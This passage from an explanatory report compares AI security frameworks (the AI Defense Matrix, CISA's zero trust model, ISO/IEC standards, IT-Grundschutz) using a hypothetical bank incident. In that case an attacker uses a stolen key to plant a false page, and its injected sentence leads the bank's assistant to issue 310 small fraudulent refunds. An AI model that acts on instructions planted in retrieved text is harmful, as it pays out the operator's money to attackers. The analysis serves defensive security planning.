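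The bank's assistant is hard to place in this grid because its model is a file, the software around the model is an application, and the assistant itself is a kind of user, since it requests refunds much as a clerk would.

### The AI Defense Matrix

*The AI Defense Matrix*, by Zeltser and Yu, presents a companion grid for AI systems. It crosses eight AI asset classes with all six functions of CSF 2.0, giving 48 cells. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, had spent a day at a trade fair in 2026 and couldn't tell which AI security products his programme needed.

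An asset gets a row only if defending it takes processes, tools or knowledge specific to AI. Assets that ordinary methods protect well belong in Yu's older matrix. A server that runs models passes this test because someone has to check how it loads model files and isolates memory on its accelerators, which ordinary server hardening doesn't cover. An earlier version had a row for bare graphics processors and containers, but Zeltser and Yu narrowed the row because these assets failed the test.

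A second rule, for close cases, puts two assets in the same row if the same team defends them with the same tools. Rented and self-hosted models therefore share a row, although the bank can guard the weights of only the self-hosted ones.

The table compares the eight rows with Google's four groups.

| Row | What it covers | Older asset class | Nearest of Google's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-workload platforms | Software that trains and serves models, and the loading of model files | Devices | Infrastructure |
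| AI orchestration tools | Agent software, plug-ins, system prompts | Devices | Application |
| AI-generated code | Programs that AI tools write | Applications | None, though faulty code could count as insecure model output |
| AI gateways and routers | Traffic to and from AI services | Networks | None |
| AI model | Weights, checkpoints, rented models | Data | Model, with stored weights under infrastructure |
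| Training data | Datasets for training and fine-tuning | Data | Data |
| Runtime AI data | Prompts, retrieved documents, memory, past conversations | Data | Split: logs under data, filters under model |
| AI agent identities | Agents' credentials, permissions and delegated authority | Users | Application |

The gateway row fills a gap in Google's map, which has no place for a gateway such as LiteLLM.

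Zeltser and Yu place the model under data, with the training set. This suits the weights, which are stored numbers that the bank can hash, copy and restore, but it suits the running model less well, because an attacker can manipulate the model's answers without touching the file. Their Protect cell for models includes both "weight protection" and "model firewalls", which are filters around a running model. A bank with a filter could therefore mark the cell as covered even if its weights are badly guarded.

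Prompt injection also falls under more than one category, with the defence against it under runtime AI data and the testing under orchestration tools. All three of Google's controls against it are in the model group, so a team moving its records from Google's scheme to the other would have to split them.

### Generic cells and rejected rows

The test applies to whole rows, so a row can contain cells where AI makes no difference. Zeltser and Yu label three such cells "generic": responding to an incident on an AI platform, restoring that platform, and switching to a spare network. There are probably more. For example, the Protect cell for training data lists only "data access control", which the bank already has for its payroll. The row is justified because the next cell covers detecting poisoned data and backdoors.

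They also list seven candidates that they rejected as separate rows:

- People who use AI, and the AI tools that staff use at work, went to the older matrix, because the controls resemble those for other software.
- Prompts are split: what users type is runtime data, and system prompts belong with orchestration tools.
- Model registries and AI bills of materials are part of the model row.
- Service accounts and keys are part of agent identities.
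- Training pipelines are divided among platforms, gateways and training data.
- AI features inside other companies' software are divided between orchestration tools and agent identities, with some of the risk left to supplier management.

The last of these may be a mistake for an organisation that buys most of its AI ready-made. If the bank's payroll supplier switched on an AI feature, no single row would prompt anyone to ask about it.

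The classes are still changing. Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* calls the gateway row "AI Traffic" and adds coding tools to the name of the orchestration row. In an article for SANS, he writes that he and Yu "are not certain" they grouped the eight classes correctly, and invites security leaders to point out gaps.

### What the second dimension adds

To use the grid, an organisation marks each cell as covered, partial or absent. For runtime AI data, the bank might find this before release:

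- Govern: covered, because the bank has rules for keeping and deleting conversations.
- Identify: partial, because its list of document sources leaves out the old complaint letters.
- Protect: partial, because the filter checks what customers type but not what the assistant retrieves.
- Detect: absent, because nobody compares the index with the approved documents.
- Respond: absent, because nobody has worked out how to cut off one source without stopping the assistant.
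- Recover: covered, because staff have rebuilt the index from approved copies in a trial.

Google's map would have led the bank to the filter, but the map includes no control for rebuilding an index. Neither the grid nor the coverage count measures how well a control works.

The grid also shows where an organisation can't simply buy a product. Zeltser and Yu catalogue 239 products that defend AI systems. By Zeltser's count, almost half of them protect runtime AI data, which is a single cell. Only nine offer anything under Respond and two under Recover, although he and Yu searched for such products. More than a quarter of the 48 cells have no product. Even if these include all three "generic" cells, at least ten others are empty.

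Zeltser explains this by citing Yu's observation that technology matters most in Identify and Protect, while Respond and Recover depend more on people. A bank that spent its whole budget on products would therefore have little help during an attack. The catalogue records which cells a product addresses, but a cell with many products is not necessarily well protected.

### Zero trust

Under NIST's definition, quoted in CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), zero trust aims for accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request on a network that the organisation treats as already compromised. Companies previously trusted most activity inside their own networks.

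A request for a refund would go through these steps:

1. The assistant's software sends the request to an enforcement point, a program that controls access to the refund tool.
2. The enforcement point passes the details to a decision point.
3. The decision point checks who is asking, the state of the machine, the account and the amount, and compares them with the bank's policy.
4. If everything matches, the enforcement point lets this request through. The next one has to pass the same checks.
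5. The software logs the decision, and later decisions can take it into account.

CISA wrote its model for US federal agencies but recommends it to others. The model has five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. These nearly match Yu's asset classes, with identity in place of users. Three capabilities apply to all five pillars: visibility and analytics, automation and orchestration, and governance. Each pillar has four stages (Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal), and an organisation can move through them faster in one pillar than in another.

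The table shows CISA's stages for managing access, applied to the account that updates the bank's document index.

| Stage | What CISA describes | What it could mean for the indexing account |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Permanent access with periodic review | One key that works until somebody cancels it |
| Initial | Access that expires, with automated review | A key that the bank replaces every month |
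| Advanced | Access for one need and one session, limited to certain actions and resources | A key for tonight's update that can add documents only to this index |
| Optimal | Automated access, just in time and just enough for each action | A separate credential for each approved document |

CISA's model resembles a layered AI framework in its pillars and cross-cutting capabilities, but its scope is different. It leaves out incident response, recovery, forensic analysis and risk acceptance, and gives no advice on using AI within zero trust. It mentions AI models under devices, as an example of a cloud asset. Zeltser and Yu classify them as data, and Google gives them their own layer.

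### An authenticated agent with a false instruction

Zero trust can stop some parts of the attack that cost the bank £13,950, but not others. It is well suited to the first step, in which the attacker used the indexing account's stolen key from an unfamiliar address. Even at the Initial stage, CISA expects an agency to check attributes such as location before it accepts an identity. At the Advanced stage, the key might have expired hours before the attacker used it.

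The decision point, however, would have approved every refund. Each request came from the real assistant over an encrypted connection, on behalf of a logged-in customer, and each payment was below the £50 limit. The decision point checks whether the assistant may pay this customer, not why it is making the payment. The assistant requested the refunds because of a sentence in a false page, which the decision point would not have checked because the sentence was not itself a request for access to the payments system.

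Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) concedes that traditional access controls won't stop agents from misusing permissions they legitimately hold. Anthropic still considers zero trust a good foundation, to which it adds separate permissions for each task and protection against memory poisoning. Narrow permissions reduce the loss from each bad decision, but the attacker got round the bank's low limit with 310 small payments.

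CISA's Optimal stage would help somewhat more, because it includes continuous authorisation that takes account of usage patterns. A sudden run of identical payments at night is unusual, so the bank might have stopped after 20 payments instead of 310. A single fraudulent payment would still look like any other customer's payment.

Another proposal is to inspect what the agent reads. SANS describes a design that checks documents for injected instructions before the agent processes them and places a zero trust proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy is an ordinary access control, but the check is an input filter and has the same weaknesses as other input filters.

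CaMeL, the agent design that labels each value with its source, comes closer to applying zero trust to text. The bank could write a policy that a passage may trigger a payment only if it comes from a signed document. This extends zero trust to checking what prompted a request as well as who made it, which CISA's five pillars don't cover.

### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are international standards for management systems. A management system is the set of policies, duties, risk assessments, audits and reviews that an organisation uses to run part of its business. ISO/IEC 27001 applies this to information security. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies it to AI and also covers matters beyond security, such as transparency and the effects of a system on people. If the assistant gave worse answers to customers who write poor English, that would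 fall under ISO/IEC 42001 even if nobody had attacked the system.

According to Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, both standards have the same basic structure, so an organisation with one system can add the other with little effort. He also finds that the standards don't clearly define where one system ends and the other begins. The bank would have to decide for itself which system covers, say, the quality of its training data.

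To certify the bank under ISO/IEC 27001, an outside auditor checks that it has assessed its risks, chosen controls, justified leaving others out, and corrected the faults its own audits found. The standard does not set a minimum effectiveness for controls. A filter that stops 60% of injected instructions would not prevent certification if the bank had measured this, recorded the remaining risk and had a manager accept it. A company whose filter stops 95% could still fail if it never assessed its risks.

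The controls annex of ISO/IEC 42001 isn't organised by layer either. Its headings include internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, use, and relations with suppliers and customers. Data is the only heading that matches one of Google's four groups. Zeltser and Yu match their model row to three of the headings, none of which requires engineers to sign a weights file.

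A management system does help keep decisions up to date, which risk maps handle badly. It requires regular reviews, with evidence that they took place, whereas nothing in a risk map prompts anyone to revisit the bank's £8,000 estimate for undeserved goodwill payments.

### ISO/IEC 27090

The ISO document closest to a risk map is ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026, after about four years of work. It offers guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating these threats, but unlike ISO/IEC 27001, it doesn't set requirements for certification.

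ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection, according to a commentary on the specialist website ISO27001security. The standard spends about a page on each threat, explaining how the attack works, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. Another part covers how mitigations affect each other, and an annex maps attacks to the system's assets and life cycle. The annex could help a bank with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate add AI threats to its existing risk assessment.

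The commentary objects that the standard deals mainly with deliberate attacks from outside and largely leaves out bugs, design flaws, power failures and insiders. The standard also concentrates on dangers to the system's owner, so it offers little protection to someone who receives a scam email written by a bank's AI assistant.

### Germany's IT-Grundschutz

Pötsch tested how much of AI security an existing catalogue can absorb. IT-Grundschutz is a security framework from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). It is compatible with ISO/IEC 27001 but far more technical, and consists of modules, each with requirements for one kind of asset or activity. An organisation models its systems by choosing the modules that apply. Pötsch compared the 2023 edition with ENISA's three-layer framework for AI security in four steps:

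1. Identify common uses of classical and generative AI.
2. Describe what each use consists of, such as hardware, models, processes and data.
3. Cover as much as possible with existing modules, and note the assets that none of them fits.
4. Analyse the risks to those assets and write requirements for new modules.

Existing modules for data protection, backups, cloud services, outsourcing, general software and Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines, could all serve for AI. Four new ones were necessary:

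- AI cyber governance: rules for adopting and monitoring AI services, and links to the EU's AI Act.
- Data: the protection and provenance of training data and the records about it.
- AI model: risks such as manipulation of the model.
- AI platform: the secure setup and operation of AI services.

Three of the four new modules correspond to Google's data, model and infrastructure groups, and the fourth, governance, corresponds to its cross-cutting controls. None covers the application. Pötsch looked for common uses in 2024 and deliberately chose practical cases over future ones. Few organisations then had an agent that could pay out money, and a chat window without tools is fairly ordinary software. The same method might well produce a fifth module for the application today.

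The study is short and has a single author, who names the missing modules without showing which uses led to each. He didn't test whether organisations that adopted them would be safer. BSI was already working on Grundschutz++, a successor to IT-Grundschutz that could change the study's starting point.

### Old entries and new ones

Pötsch and Zeltser agree only in part on where existing security falls short. Both treat the model as something new. Zeltser reports that established vendors extended their products to training data and AI platforms, while Pötsch found no suitable module for either. These findings are compatible because a vendor can extend a data security product before anyone has written the requirements for using it. But a product listed under "training data" in Zeltser's catalogue may only control access, in which case the bank would still have to look for poisoned examples.

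They differ most over agents. Zeltser and Yu justify their row for agent identities by arguing that traditional identity systems can't manage an agent's life cycle, limit it to certain capabilities or reduce its authority as it delegates. The first two claims seem too strong. CISA's identity pillar already covers "non-person entities", and its higher stages call for access limited to single actions. Reducing authority as agents delegate is harder to find in the older models.

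| Part of the bank's systems | Existing entry | What the entry lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, networks, staff accounts | Devices, networks, identity | Little, apart from the safe loading of model files |
| Refund tool | Applications | Little: checking the payment records is ordinary code |
| The assistant's credentials | Identity | Whose authority the assistant is using at each step |
| Document index | Data | Valid text that works as an instruction |
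| Weights of the complaint-sorting model | Data | Behaviour that no check on the file reveals |
| Examples for fine-tuning | Data | Poisoned examples that look normal |

Existing security models already cover most of the controls that protect machines, accounts and ordinary code. AI security frameworks add controls on text and numbers that change what a system does, and on authority that a person delegates to an agent.

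Sources disagree on whether these entries need a separate section. In the forum post *Part 2*, kmithilesh (2026), an employee of the security company Netskope, proposes adding a sixth pillar for AI to CISA's model, because the existing pillars can verify an agent's identity but not its intent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its international partners instead "strongly recommend" that organisations fit the risks of agents into their existing security model, in guidance on agents quoted by Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

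The bank's incident supports integration. A separate AI team would have been responsible for the false page, and the identity team for the stolen key used to plant it. If the bank adds "text that works as an instruction" to its existing entry for the document index, one owner has to consider both who can write to the index and what the assistant does with what they write.
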